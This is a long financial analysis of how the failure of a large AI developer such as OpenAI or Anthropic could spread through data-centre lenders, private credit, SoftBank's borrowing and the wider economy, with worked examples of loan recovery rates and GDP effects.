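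Google has guaranteed rent owed to data-centre owners that used to mine bitcoin. One of them, TeraWulf, leased a site in New York State to Fluidstack, a young specialist AI cloud whose promise to pay would not have satisfied many lenders. In August 2025 Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, in return for rights to acquire about 14 per cent of TeraWulf. TeraWulf then sold $3.2 billion of bonds to pay for construction. Google gave a similar guarantee of $1.4 billion for Fluidstack's lease with Cipher Mining. In December 2025 it backed Fluidstack's rent on a Louisiana campus owned by Hut 8, where Anthropic is due to use the computing capacity.

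Who loses depends on the size of the guarantee and the rent from a new tenant. Suppose a tenant owes rent of 10 a year for ten years, a guarantor covers up to 60, and the tenant fails after two years, still owing 80.

| What happens to the building | New rent | Guarantor pays | Owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tenant pays the full 10 a year | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| A new tenant pays 5 a year | 40 | 40 | 0 |
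| The building stays empty | 0 | 60 | 20 |

With Google's guarantee, the owner's lenders depend mainly on Google's credit instead of the tenant's, so they charge less and lend more. The guarantee shifts most of the possible loss to Google but doesn't make the tenant any more likely to pay. It may also increase the amount at risk, because lenders might not have financed the building without it. Google can afford the sums involved, but if Anthropic failed, Google could have to pay them in the same year that it lost Anthropic's payments and wrote off its stake in the company.

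Owners without such a guarantor point to their long leases. The large investment firms Blue Owl, Ares and Blackstone all do so, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). But a long lease protects the owner only while the tenant can pay the rent, and many of the loans are shorter than the leases. The rating agency Moody's has drawn attention to construction delays and to loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. OpenAI could run out of cash in the same period.

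A tenant's weakness could hurt an owner when the owner's loan falls due, even if the tenant has never missed a payment. Suppose an owner owes 75 on a building worth 100. If doubts about the tenant have cut the building's value to 80 by the time the loan falls due, and new lenders offer 70 per cent of that, the owner can borrow only 56. It then has to find the other 19 or give up the building. Investors have already asked for a discount on the Project Jupiter loan.

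### What idle capacity could rent for

In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). In October, Amazon and other providers also said that demand exceeded what they could supply.

By December some sellers were having trouble. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an excess of supply that had appeared within weeks. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they did not need. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) described one of them, a well-known company that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. It had rented enough servers for its busiest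 periods and was paying for idle ones between training runs. Prices for multi-year rentals were falling.

Short-term rents for Nvidia's chips were still high, with some rising and others falling. On 28 November, renting a B200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, cost an estimated $9.52 an hour, up 4.7 per cent in a week. The newer B300 cost $10.85, down 5.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the older H100 and H200 rose.

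Part of the explanation may be that customers want large clusters of chips with fast connections, which they need to train frontier models. Elon Musk said in early December that rents for these clusters were rising sharply, while rents for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections were falling (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026). Musk's company SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, but his claim fits both sets of reports.

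The shortage would therefore help whoever had to re-let OpenAI's best data centres, as long as Anthropic, Google, Meta or another large developer wanted a whole site, which few companies could use. A provider that had to divide the capacity among hundreds of smaller customers would be selling in the part of the market where prices were already weak.

### How much a lender would recover from three-year-old chips

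The November price allows a rough estimate of the recovery rate. Suppose a B200 costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and a lender finances $40,000 of it. The loan is due in equal parts over five years. The borrower defaults after three years, still owing $16,000, and the lender sells the chip.

A buyer would pay for the income the chip can still earn. The calculation below assumes that the chip works for three more years and is rented out 75 per cent of the time. Electricity, space and staff cost $1 an hour, whether or not the chip is rented. The buyer wants a return of 20 per cent a year, so three years of income is worth 2.11 times one year's income. Selling the chip costs the lender a tenth of the price.

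recovery rate = (0.75 × hourly rent − $1) × 8,760 hours × 2.11 × 0.9 ÷ $16,000

The recovery rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, because the lender must return any surplus.

| Hourly rent when the chip is three years old | Share of the November 2026 price | Income per year after running costs | Lender receives | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.76 | 50 per cent | $22,500 | $16,000 | 100 per cent |
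| $2.62 | 28 per cent | $8,500 | $16,000 | 100 per cent |
| $2.38 | 25 per cent | $6,900 | $13,000 | 81 per cent |
| $1.90 | 20 per cent | $3,700 | $7,100 | 44 per cent |
| $1.43 | 15 per cent | $600 | $1,200 | 8 per cent |

The lender is safe until the rent falls by almost three-quarters, but below that point the amount it recovers drops very quickly. Running costs stay the same when rents fall, so a 40 per cent fall, from $2.38 to $1.43, removes about nine-tenths of the chip's value.

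A fall of three-quarters is plausible. Rents for the H100 dropped from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to around $2 less than two years later as supply caught up with demand, even though no large developer had failed. The same percentage fall would leave the B200's lender with 81 cents on the dollar. But customers were paying more for H100s in late November 2026, about four years after the chip's launch, so old chips can hold their value in a shortage.

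The table probably makes the loan look somewhat too safe. The $9.52 is an estimated market price during a shortage, and customers who sign for several years usually pay less. Assuming a long-term price of $5 for the B200, the lender starts to lose money after the price falls by 48 per cent instead of 72 per cent.

A fire sale would lower the price of chips further. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a vehicle that owns chips for Anthropic's use. If Anthropic did not honour its commitment, the vehicle might have to sell them, perhaps while other developers' creditors were also selling chips.

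If one developer failed during a shortage, lenders with three-year-old chips as collateral could expect to recover all or nearly all of their money. In a general slump, a reasonable central guess is 40 to 50 cents on the dollar, but the range is wide. Quartz (2026) cites an estimate that first-lien loans, which have the first claim on a borrower's assets, have recovered less than 40 cents on average over the past five years. A guarantee from CoreWeave would raise the recovery only if CoreWeave could still pay.

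### Who holds the loans

Investors in ordinary bonds hold much of the debt behind the AI build-out. According to 樊, technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of it, and borrowing for advanced computing grew from less than 6 per cent of investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31 per cent in 2026. These bondholders rely on companies such as Amazon and Meta to repay them, and those companies could survive a developer's failure.

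High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold most of the riskier debt and shares, according to the Federal Reserve report described by EconoTimes. Private credit funds will probably lend far more. Gilmore (2026), in *The AI build-out frenzy*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that they will provide about $700 billion for data centres through 2028. The Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body of financial authorities, put the whole private credit market at $1.5 trillion to $2.0 trillion at the end of 2024, so the forecast lending equals more than a third of it. It equals a fifth of the market on an industry group's wider estimate of $3.5 trillion, reported in Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026).

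If a tenth of that $700 billion defaulted and lenders recovered 44 per cent, they would lose about $39 billion, or 2 per cent of a $2 trillion market. The industry could absorb that loss if it were spread evenly, but it probably would not be. Ares has reportedly found that repayment of more than 100 recent financings depended on eight companies' ability to pay. If each financing depended on one of these companies, a single company's failure would affect about a dozen financings on average.

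An investor may not notice this concentration in its portfolio. Chicago Booth points out that data-centre debt can appear under real estate, infrastructure or structured credit. A pension fund that bought some of each to spread its risk might have financed three data centres with the same tenant.

The Financial Stability Board warned in May 2026 that private credit had never been through a long downturn at its present size. Borrowers tend to be weaker and more indebted than those in comparable public markets, outsiders struggle to check what the loans are worth, and more borrowers are adding interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash. The Board named technology as one of the sectors where lending is concentrated. But its warning is about private credit in general, and much of the technology lending goes to software companies, so it is weak evidence about data-centre loans.

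Before any large AI developer had defaulted, some investors were already pulling money out of business development companies, US funds that lend to smaller firms, and the funds were limiting withdrawals, according to 樊. Such limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply. But withdrawals still leave a fund with less to lend, and CoreWeave and many data-centre owners will need new loans by 2029.

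Banks are better protected, because when a bank lends $30 to a fund that owns loans worth $100, the fund's investors bear the first $70 of losses. The Financial Stability Board counted about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, including money the funds had not yet drawn, while commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. Banks' exposure was less than 0.5 per cent of their total assets, according to a news report on the study carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Banks could still face sudden demands for cash if the funds stopped lending, because some companies that borrow from the funds also have bank credit lines and might draw on them.

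Banks also lend to data centres directly, and some want to reduce that exposure. Joel Holsinger of Ares says the banks are not acting out of fear, according to ION Analytics' *Ares’ co-head of alternative credit*. Many use a significant risk transfer, in which the bank keeps the loans but pays an investor to cover some of the losses. If an investor covers the first $100 million of losses on $1 billion of loans, the bank loses nothing if losses total $60 million, but $150 million if they total $250 million. The cover works well against a few unrelated defaults. Loans that depend on the same tenant are more likely to fail together, which could exhaust it. Holsinger said there was "a lot of concentrated risk" in banks' data-centre lending.

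Life insurers have less room for losses because they owe most of their assets to policyholders. Suppose an insurer has assets of 100, owes 92 and has put 10 into loans secured on chips. If all those loans defaulted and it recovered 44 per cent, it would lose 5.6, or 70 per cent of its capital of 8. With only 2 in such loans, it would lose 14 per cent of its capital. 樊 reports that borrowing by life insurers was still historically high in late 2026.

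The firms that make the loans sometimes own the insurers that hold them. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) argues that private equity firms can offload bad loans from their private credit businesses onto their life insurers. If such an insurer failed, state guaranty funds would cover policyholders' claims, usually up to a limit, and would collect the money from other insurers. Many pension funds also invest in private credit, as the Center for American Progress (2026) points out in *Private Credit Poses Risks to Americans' Savings and the Financial System*. In a traditional pension scheme, the employer would have to make up a shortfall, while people with individual retirement accounts would bear the loss themselves.

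## SoftBank and FTX: when the investor is the weak link

SoftBank owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI and bought much of that stake with borrowed money, so a fall in OpenAI's value could hurt SoftBank's lenders as well as its shareholders. Trouble can also spread from an investor to a developer. Anthropic's largest early investor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, but Anthropic was almost unharmed because FTX had already paid for its shares.

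### How SoftBank paid for its stake

SoftBank is a Japanese holding company run by its founder, Masayoshi Son. Its main assets are shares in other companies, above all OpenAI and the British chip designer Arm. It began investing in OpenAI in September 2024 and had put in $34.6 billion by February 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It then promised another $30 billion, which it paid in equal instalments in April, July and October, bringing the total to $64.6 billion.

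SoftBank paid for the earlier shares partly by selling other investments. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to invest some of the money in OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). Over the year to March 2026 it raised $49.6 billion from asset sales and bonds, and another $15 billion from bridge loans, as its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, explains in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term finance.

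The $30 billion promised in 2026 came mainly from debt. SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan in March, drew $30 billion of it, and decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion early, in September (SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026)). But it was also borrowing heavily elsewhere, raising a record $56.5 billion in the three months to September, including an $11.9 billion bank loan, $10 billion of dollar bonds and about $6 billion of yen bonds, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026). The bank loan lasts two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), so it falls due around September 2028, when OpenAI projects it would run out of cash if it raised no more.

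The group's financing costs more than doubled in that quarter, to ¥462 billion, or about $2.9 billion. Goto argues that SoftBank can afford higher interest because its investments, such as Alibaba and Arm, have earned far more than its loans cost. However, a rise in OpenAI's value does not produce cash until SoftBank sells shares or borrows against them.

### What a halving of OpenAI's value would do

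SoftBank judges its own safety by its loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. It aims to keep the ratio below 25 per cent in normal times and below 35 per cent in an emergency. At the end of March 2026 the ratio was 17.0 per cent, and its holdings were worth ¥40.1 trillion more than its net debt, or about $251 billion. Those two figures are enough to work out the rest:

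value of holdings = $251 billion ÷ (1 − 0.17) = $302 billion

net debt = $302 billion × 0.17 = $51 billion

According to the company-data site Envalith, SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $79.6 billion on the same date, or 26 per cent of its holdings. If the stake had lost half its value, SoftBank's holdings would have fallen to $262 billion and the ratio would have risen to only 19.6 per cent.

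SoftBank invested another $30 billion after March. The middle column of the table adds this to both its debt and its holdings, assuming that SoftBank borrowed all of it and that nothing else changed. The last column also includes about $25 billion that SoftBank has borrowed against its Arm shares. SoftBank Group leaves such loans out of both sides of its ratio.

| OpenAI's value | March 2026 | With the later $30 billion | With the Arm loan as well |
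|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.0 per cent | 24.5 per cent | 29.8 per cent |
| Halved | 19.6 per cent | 29.3 per cent | 35.2 per cent |
| Zero | 23.1 per cent | 36.6 per cent | 43.0 per cent |

If OpenAI's value halved, SoftBank would probably pass its normal limit but not its emergency one, using its own definition of the ratio. To get back to 25 per cent, it would have to sell about $16 billion of holdings and use the money to repay debt. If its other holdings lost a quarter of their value at the same time, the ratio would reach about 37 per cent. That combination is plausible, because bad news about OpenAI would probably hurt Arm's shares too.

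The estimate depends on OpenAI's starting valuation. Singh reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September. That was exactly $20 billion more than in March, and SoftBank had paid a total of $20 billion in April and July, so it had recorded no change in the value of the shares it already held. Those figures fit the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round early in the year, which would fall to about $426 billion if halved. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI shares were trading privately below that $852 billion valuation, with about five sellers for every buyer in some venues. If OpenAI completes its current round at $1.25 trillion, however, SoftBank's stake will be worth roughly $160 billion.

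The rating agency S&P already rated SoftBank's debt as junk. In March 2026 it lowered the outlook from stable to negative because it feared that SoftBank's concentrated investment in OpenAI could leave it short of cash, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. SoftBank's cash position, which includes some bonds, fell from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion between March and June, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*.

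Markets had become much more worried by December. The price of a credit default swap on SoftBank's debt reached about 585 basis points, its highest since 2009 (Faisal, 2026, *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls*). With a recovery rate of 40 per cent, that price implies a nearly 10 per cent chance of default each year. This estimate is probably too high, for the same reasons as with Oracle.

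### Margin calls and forced sales

A margin loan is a loan secured by shares. If the share price falls too far, the lender can make a margin call, which requires the borrower to provide more collateral or repay part of the loan at once.

Suppose an investor borrows 25 against shares worth 100, and the loan may not exceed 40 per cent of the shares' value. The loan stays within that limit unless the shares fall below 62.5. If they fall to 50, the investor must repay 5 or pledge another 12.5 worth of shares. If it does neither, the lender can sell the shares. The investor can therefore run out of cash while its shares are still worth twice what it owes.

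SoftBank's $25 billion loan against Arm shares works this way, though its exact triggers are not public. Because Arm is listed, the lenders can see the value of their collateral fall minute by minute. A collapse at OpenAI that frightened investors in all AI companies could therefore lead to a margin call on SoftBank, even if Arm had lost no customers.

In August 2026 SoftBank also borrowed $10 billion through a loan linked to its OpenAI shares. It had cut its target to $6 billion in May and got the full $10 billion only after the parent company guaranteed the loan, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. Lenders hesitated at first because OpenAI is not listed. The Next Web pointed out that when SoftBank borrowed $8 billion against Alibaba shares in 2018, its lenders could have sold those shares on the stock exchange the morning after a default.

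Singh reports that SoftBank has not formally pledged its OpenAI shares for this loan, although less detailed news reports usually describe them as collateral. The loan is secured by a cash account, and SoftBank must add cash or repay the loan if the shares lose enough value. This would affect SoftBank much like a margin call, since it would need cash just when its largest investments were falling. The lenders look fairly safe, because the loan is only about a tenth of the stake's value. But Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) noted that many of them had also lent SoftBank money to buy the stake, so their exposure to OpenAI is larger than this one loan.

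To meet a margin call, SoftBank would first use its cash and then sell whatever it could quickly. The Paypers lists the phone company T-Mobile US and the chip maker Intel among SoftBank's holdings. If SoftBank sold a large block of T-Mobile shares, their price would probably fall, and other T-Mobile shareholders would lose money because of a company that has little to do with T-Mobile.

T-Mobile would still have the same customers and cash, so buyers looking for a bargain would probably limit the fall in its share price. Smaller companies in which SoftBank is a leading shareholder would find it harder to absorb a sale. Selling gradually would also reduce the losses, but SoftBank's financing policy may leave it less time to do so. Goto prefers borrowing against shares to selling them, because a seller gives up any later gains. Each such loan keeps SoftBank invested but adds another lender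 that may demand cash in the same week as the others.

SoftBank would also lose a tenant if OpenAI failed, because its subsidiary SB Energy is building data centres for OpenAI in Texas and Ohio. SoftBank intends to borrow for such projects without a guarantee from the parent company, which should limit its loss to what it has invested in them. But this does not protect it from every loss. In the September quarter SoftBank lost $3.7 billion on advance payments for equipment after its American data-centre plans changed, though it may get up to $2.1 billion back through future purchases.

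### What FTX's bankruptcy did to Anthropic

FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, belonged mainly to Sam Bankman-Fried. In the spring of 2022 they supplied $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in its second large funding round. Anthropic had raised $124 million before that, so about 70 per cent of its total funding had come from Bankman-Fried's firms. When FTX went bankrupt that November, it owed its customers about $8 billion that it did not have. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

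The managers who took over FTX kept the Anthropic shares for more than a year and then sold them in two stages. In March 2024 they agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million to roughly two dozen buyers. The largest buyer, a company linked to the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, took $500 million of the shares. The trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity bought smaller amounts. A few months later the managers sold the rest for $452 million, with the venture firm G Squared as the largest buyer. FTX's creditors received about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

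The managers sold the stake at close to the market price. Buyers paid about $30 a share for just under 8 per cent of Anthropic, which valued the company at roughly $17 billion, while other investors were buying new shares at a valuation of $18 billion. The managers did not have to sell quickly, and by 2024 investors were eager to own part of an AI developer. But FTX's creditors missed most of the gain. Even if later share issues had reduced the stake to 3 per cent, it would have been worth $42 billion at Anthropic's late-2026 valuation of $1.4 trillion.

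Anthropic lost little because the money was already in its bank account. FTX's managers could have tried to reclaim it, but FTX had received shares of comparable value for it, and those shares were rising, so the managers had more to gain by selling the shares than by suing Anthropic. The shares also carried no votes, so neither FTX's managers nor the shares' new owners could interfere in how Anthropic was run. Google invested about $300 million around the start of 2023, and Anthropic raised another $450 million that May.

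Charities that relied on Bankman-Fried fared much worse. The FTX Future Fund, which gave money to research on AI safety and other causes, had promised grants that it could no longer pay. Some charities also had to return donations, because a donor gets nothing of comparable value in exchange. Effective Ventures agreed to give back about $27 million.

### Money already paid and money still to come

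If SoftBank had failed in early July 2026, OpenAI would have kept the $20 billion it had received that year but might never have received the last $10 billion. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion over the year, so the missing instalment would have covered between two and three months of that. It could have claimed damages for the unpaid instalment, but it would have had to do so alongside SoftBank's other creditors in bankruptcy.

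That danger passed when SoftBank paid the last instalment in October. OpenAI has received the $64.6 billion, less whatever SoftBank paid to earlier shareholders, and ordinarily would not have to repay any of it if SoftBank went bankrupt. SoftBank's creditors would probably sell the OpenAI shares to someone else, as FTX's did. But a block worth about $110 billion would be far harder to sell, and the sale could lower the price of any new shares OpenAI was trying to sell.

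OpenAI would also lose a likely buyer of those new shares. It may need about $147 billion by the end of 2030. If SoftBank provided 13 per cent of that, in line with its present stake, it would need $19 billion. Borrowing this would raise its estimated loan-to-value ratio from 24.5 to about 29 per cent, above its normal limit, even if OpenAI's value never fell. SoftBank may therefore have to stop adding to its investment, or sell other assets to continue.

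A fall in OpenAI's valuation would make this worse. SoftBank would have less to borrow against, OpenAI would find it harder to raise money, and its valuation might fall again. Investors already treat the two companies as closely linked. In the summer, reports that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing cut SoftBank's market value by about $38 billion in one session, according to The Next Web (2026), although OpenAI had neither missed a payment nor changed a contract.

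SoftBank is more likely to decline to invest in OpenAI again than to break an existing promise. Other investors could take its place, as they took FTX's at Anthropic, but Anthropic needed hundreds of millions of dollars at the start of a boom. OpenAI may need a hundred times as much when investors are already hesitating. OpenAI also depends on SoftBank to build data centres, and a half-finished campus is harder to replace than a shareholder.

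### Who else would lose money on shares

Cloud providers and Nvidia would share the losses with the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and with investors that have no other business with the developers. Sovereign wealth funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore own shares in one or both developers. These funds can usually bear a large loss because they have little debt and no depositors who can demand their money back. Venture funds such as Thrive Capital, an early backer of OpenAI, also invest mostly without borrowing. Their losses would fall on the pension funds, universities and wealthy families whose money they manage, and the venture firms would find it harder to raise their next fund.

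Employees could lose their jobs and much of their savings at the same time. In an unlisted company, they also usually rank behind outside investors, who tend to hold preferred shares that entitle them to get their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. If those investors put 150 into a developer and its sale leaves 100 after debts, they can take the whole 100, and employees with ordinary shares get nothing. SoftBank's latest OpenAI shares are preferred shares that turn into ordinary ones if OpenAI lists.

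Anthropic's listing has passed some of the risk to the public. People who bought the shares directly chose that risk, but many others will hold shares through pension and index funds. An index fund has to buy a company's shares once they join the index the fund tracks, whatever its managers think of the price. For most savers, Anthropic would be a small part of a broad portfolio. If it made up 2 per cent of a pension fund and became worthless, the fund would lose 2 per cent, plus whatever its other technology shares lost at the same time.

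## What a failure would do to markets and the economy, and whether governments would step in

At its third-quarter rate of spending, OpenAI pays its suppliers and staff about $84 billion a year, so they would lose at most that much in the first year if it stopped paying them. American households held about $51.2 trillion of shares in 2025, including shares held through funds and pension plans. A 1 per cent fall in share prices would cost those households about $512 billion, or about six times as much.

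If a developer fails to pay its cloud provider, the provider may be unable to pay its own lenders, while most savers whose shares have fallen don't owe anyone money. But a fall in AI shares affects millions of people who have no contract with a developer, and it makes raising money harder for every AI company at once.

### Large falls in AI shares, and no defaults

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that roughly matched American ones at a much lower reported cost, and investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Shares in Broadcom, Oracle and several electricity companies also fell by more than a tenth, but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only about 1.5 per cent. Nvidia rose 8.8 per cent the next day, recovering just over two-fifths of the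 loss. No large company defaulted.

South Korea had a much bigger crash. Its main share index, the KOSPI, fell 44 per cent in 40 days in June and July 2026, and investors lost about $2.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. The memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up over half of the index. Investors sold because the large technology companies had seen little return on their AI spending so far and might order less of the memory that AI chips need. Neither chipmaker defaulted. A fall in a company's share price doesn't increase its debts, and by October demand for AI computing again exceeded supply.

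The Korean crash did not drag the American market down for long, since the Nasdaq's later slide began only in early October. Chinese technology shares fell about 40 per cent on the STAR 50 index between July and October, but export limits and weak demand within China explain much of that.

US share prices fell in November 2026 for several reasons, including the upheaval around Jensen Huang, who was no longer Nvidia's chief executive, worry about rising AI spending, and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. By 20 November the S&P 500 was 10 per cent below its record, and a few days later the more technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 had fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak. Shares in Nvidia and the newly listed Anthropic dropped sharply. No large AI developer or cloud provider had defaulted by early December.

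These episodes are good evidence that AI shares can fall a long way without causing bankruptcies. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer failed, because in all three the developers kept paying their suppliers. The November fall also came after two years of heavy borrowing, and it affected companies that needed new money. OpenAI was struggling to complete its funding round, and the price of insuring SoftBank's debt rose to its highest since 2009. Lenders had begun to worry before the fall, and the price of a five-year credit default swap on Oracle reached a record 261 basis points on 8 October.

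News about OpenAI also moves share prices well before default becomes a concern. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* reported in December 2025 that technology shares had moved in response to a suggestion that Oracle might finish some of OpenAI's data centres late.

Fear of a bubble is a poor guide to when a crash will come. Researchers at London Business School and Cambridge used language models to analyse about 486,000 articles from *The Economist*, going back to 1843. In November 2026 they put the probability of an AI bubble at 97 per cent. But their method implied that a major crash follows a reported bubble within six months about 20 per cent of the time, while the actual historical figure was 5.7 per cent.

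### How much American growth depends on AI investment

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November 2026 that AI investment had provided about 65 per cent of American economic growth over the previous three quarters, according to *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He added that the true share was "likely somewhat smaller" because the United States imports much of the equipment.

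Imports matter because gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, not what it buys:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a cloud provider spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so American GDP rises by only $40 million. The other $60 million counts towards Taiwan's GDP.

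Adjusting for imports can change the estimate a great deal. In February 2026 Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that AI had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. His figure differs from Slok's partly because of how imports are treated, and partly because the two cover different periods and building has sped up since.

AI investment accounts for a much larger share of American growth than of the American economy. By one estimate it was about 3.6 per cent of GDP in 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent for the railways of the nineteenth century. Its share of growth is large because spending has been rising so fast, and growth would slow even if spending only levelled off.

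The table shows what would happen to an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, using Slok's 65 per cent and the 3.6 per cent estimate. The last column assumes half of the spending goes on imports.

| AI investment over the next year | Growth if nothing is imported | Growth if half is imported |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising as before | 2.0 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Stays level | 0.7 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
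| Falls by a quarter | −0.2 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| Falls by half | −1.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

If half of the equipment is imported, AI investment could halve and the economy would still grow slightly. Much of the harm would instead fall on Taiwan, South Korea and other countries that make the equipment.

The table leaves out the effect on household spending. Economists often estimate that people spend between 2 and 5 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. The next table uses 3 cents, household shareholdings of $51.2 trillion and annual output of $32 trillion.

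| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Spending lost per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $5.1 trillion | $154 billion | 0.5 per cent |
| 20 per cent | $10.2 trillion | $307 billion | 1.0 per cent |
| 49 per cent, as after the dot-com boom | $25.1 trillion | $753 billion | 2.4 per cent |

A 20 per cent fall in shares and a halving of AI investment would together reduce GDP by 1.9 to 2.8 per cent, depending on imports. That would probably cause a recession, because the slowdown would also put some people out of work and make businesses more cautious.

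The dot-com crash suggests the damage could be milder. American share prices fell by almost half between 2000 and 2002, but the economy still grew by about 1 per cent in 2001. The Federal Reserve helped by cutting its interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent that year. In October 2026 the rate was between 3.75 and 4 per cent, too low to repeat a cut of 4.75 points, and the Fed was planning to raise it to control inflation.

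The building boom could also slow without any financial trouble. In the November elections, measures restricting data centres passed in 44 places, and the incoming governors of Texas and Georgia have talked about pausing new projects. Such delays would reduce growth but also make existing data centres scarcer and easier to re-let if a developer failed.

### Scenarios for an AI downturn

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would lower global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points. The IMF was then expecting growth of 3.3 per cent, so the world economy would still have grown, but more slowly. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, until recently the IMF's second most senior official, estimated that a crash as large as the dot-com one would cost American households more than $20 trillion and cut American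 growth by about two percentage points, before counting any fall in investment.

Central banks also run stress tests to check whether banks could keep lending through a severe recession. In the Bank of England's 2025 test, a global supply shock cut British output by 5 per cent and raised unemployment to 8.5 per cent. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 test, American unemployment rose to 10 per cent. Both tests give an idea of how much the banks could withstand, though neither was designed around AI.

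| Scenario | What sets it off | Estimated or assumed damage | Does an AI developer default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | A moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit | Global growth 0.4 points lower | No |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | A crash as large as the dot-com one | American growth about 2 points lower | No |
| Bank of England, 2025 | A global supply shock | British output 5 per cent lower | No |
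| Federal Reserve, 2026 | A severe global recession | American unemployment at 10 per cent | No |

The Federal Reserve's test comes closest to modelling a default. It requires banks with large trading businesses to assume that the trading partner to which they are most exposed suddenly fails. But that partner would normally be another financial firm, not a company that rents computing power.

None of these scenarios therefore models how a developer's unpaid computing bill would affect its cloud provider and that provider's lenders. A fall in share prices and a default would probably happen together, so their effects need to be combined. The IMF's 0.4 points would be too low if a default also made lenders refuse to refinance companies such as CoreWeave. Adding every loss from the earlier stress tests to Gopinath's estimate would count some losses twice, because the share prices of Microsoft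 or Oracle would already reflect the payments they expected to lose.

The Bank of England is running another exercise that may help fill the gap. It is asking private equity and private credit firms, and the banks that lend to them, how they would respond to a severe global downturn, and plans to publish the results in 2027. This kind of exercise can show whether many firms would try to sell the same assets or stop lending at the same time, which a test of individual banks can miss.

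Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser who now works for the investment manager PGIM, told Axios that Microsoft and Meta buy chips partly because they fear being left behind. If OpenAI stumbled, he said, that fear would fade, orders would drop, and "maybe as much as 50%" of the investment supporting growth could stop. In his scenario, chips would then lose value, along with the loans they secure.

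Singh's chain of events is plausible, but its first step is uncertain. If OpenAI failed because customers preferred Gemini or Claude, Google and Anthropic would need more chips, and Microsoft and Meta would have little reason to stop buying them. Investment is much more likely to halve if OpenAI's failure convinces its rivals that customers will never pay enough. The investor Paul Kedrosky went further than Singh, telling Axios that an OpenAI crisis could freeze the "whole interlocking structure". That would require lenders to abandon strong companies as well as weak ones, which they did not do in any of the three market falls.

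### What worried the Federal Reserve in October 2026

Federal Reserve officials were much less worried a year earlier. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November 2025 that the AI boom did not have the hallmarks of the dot-com bubble, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). One of his reasons was that AI companies had not borrowed much, though he noted that this could change.

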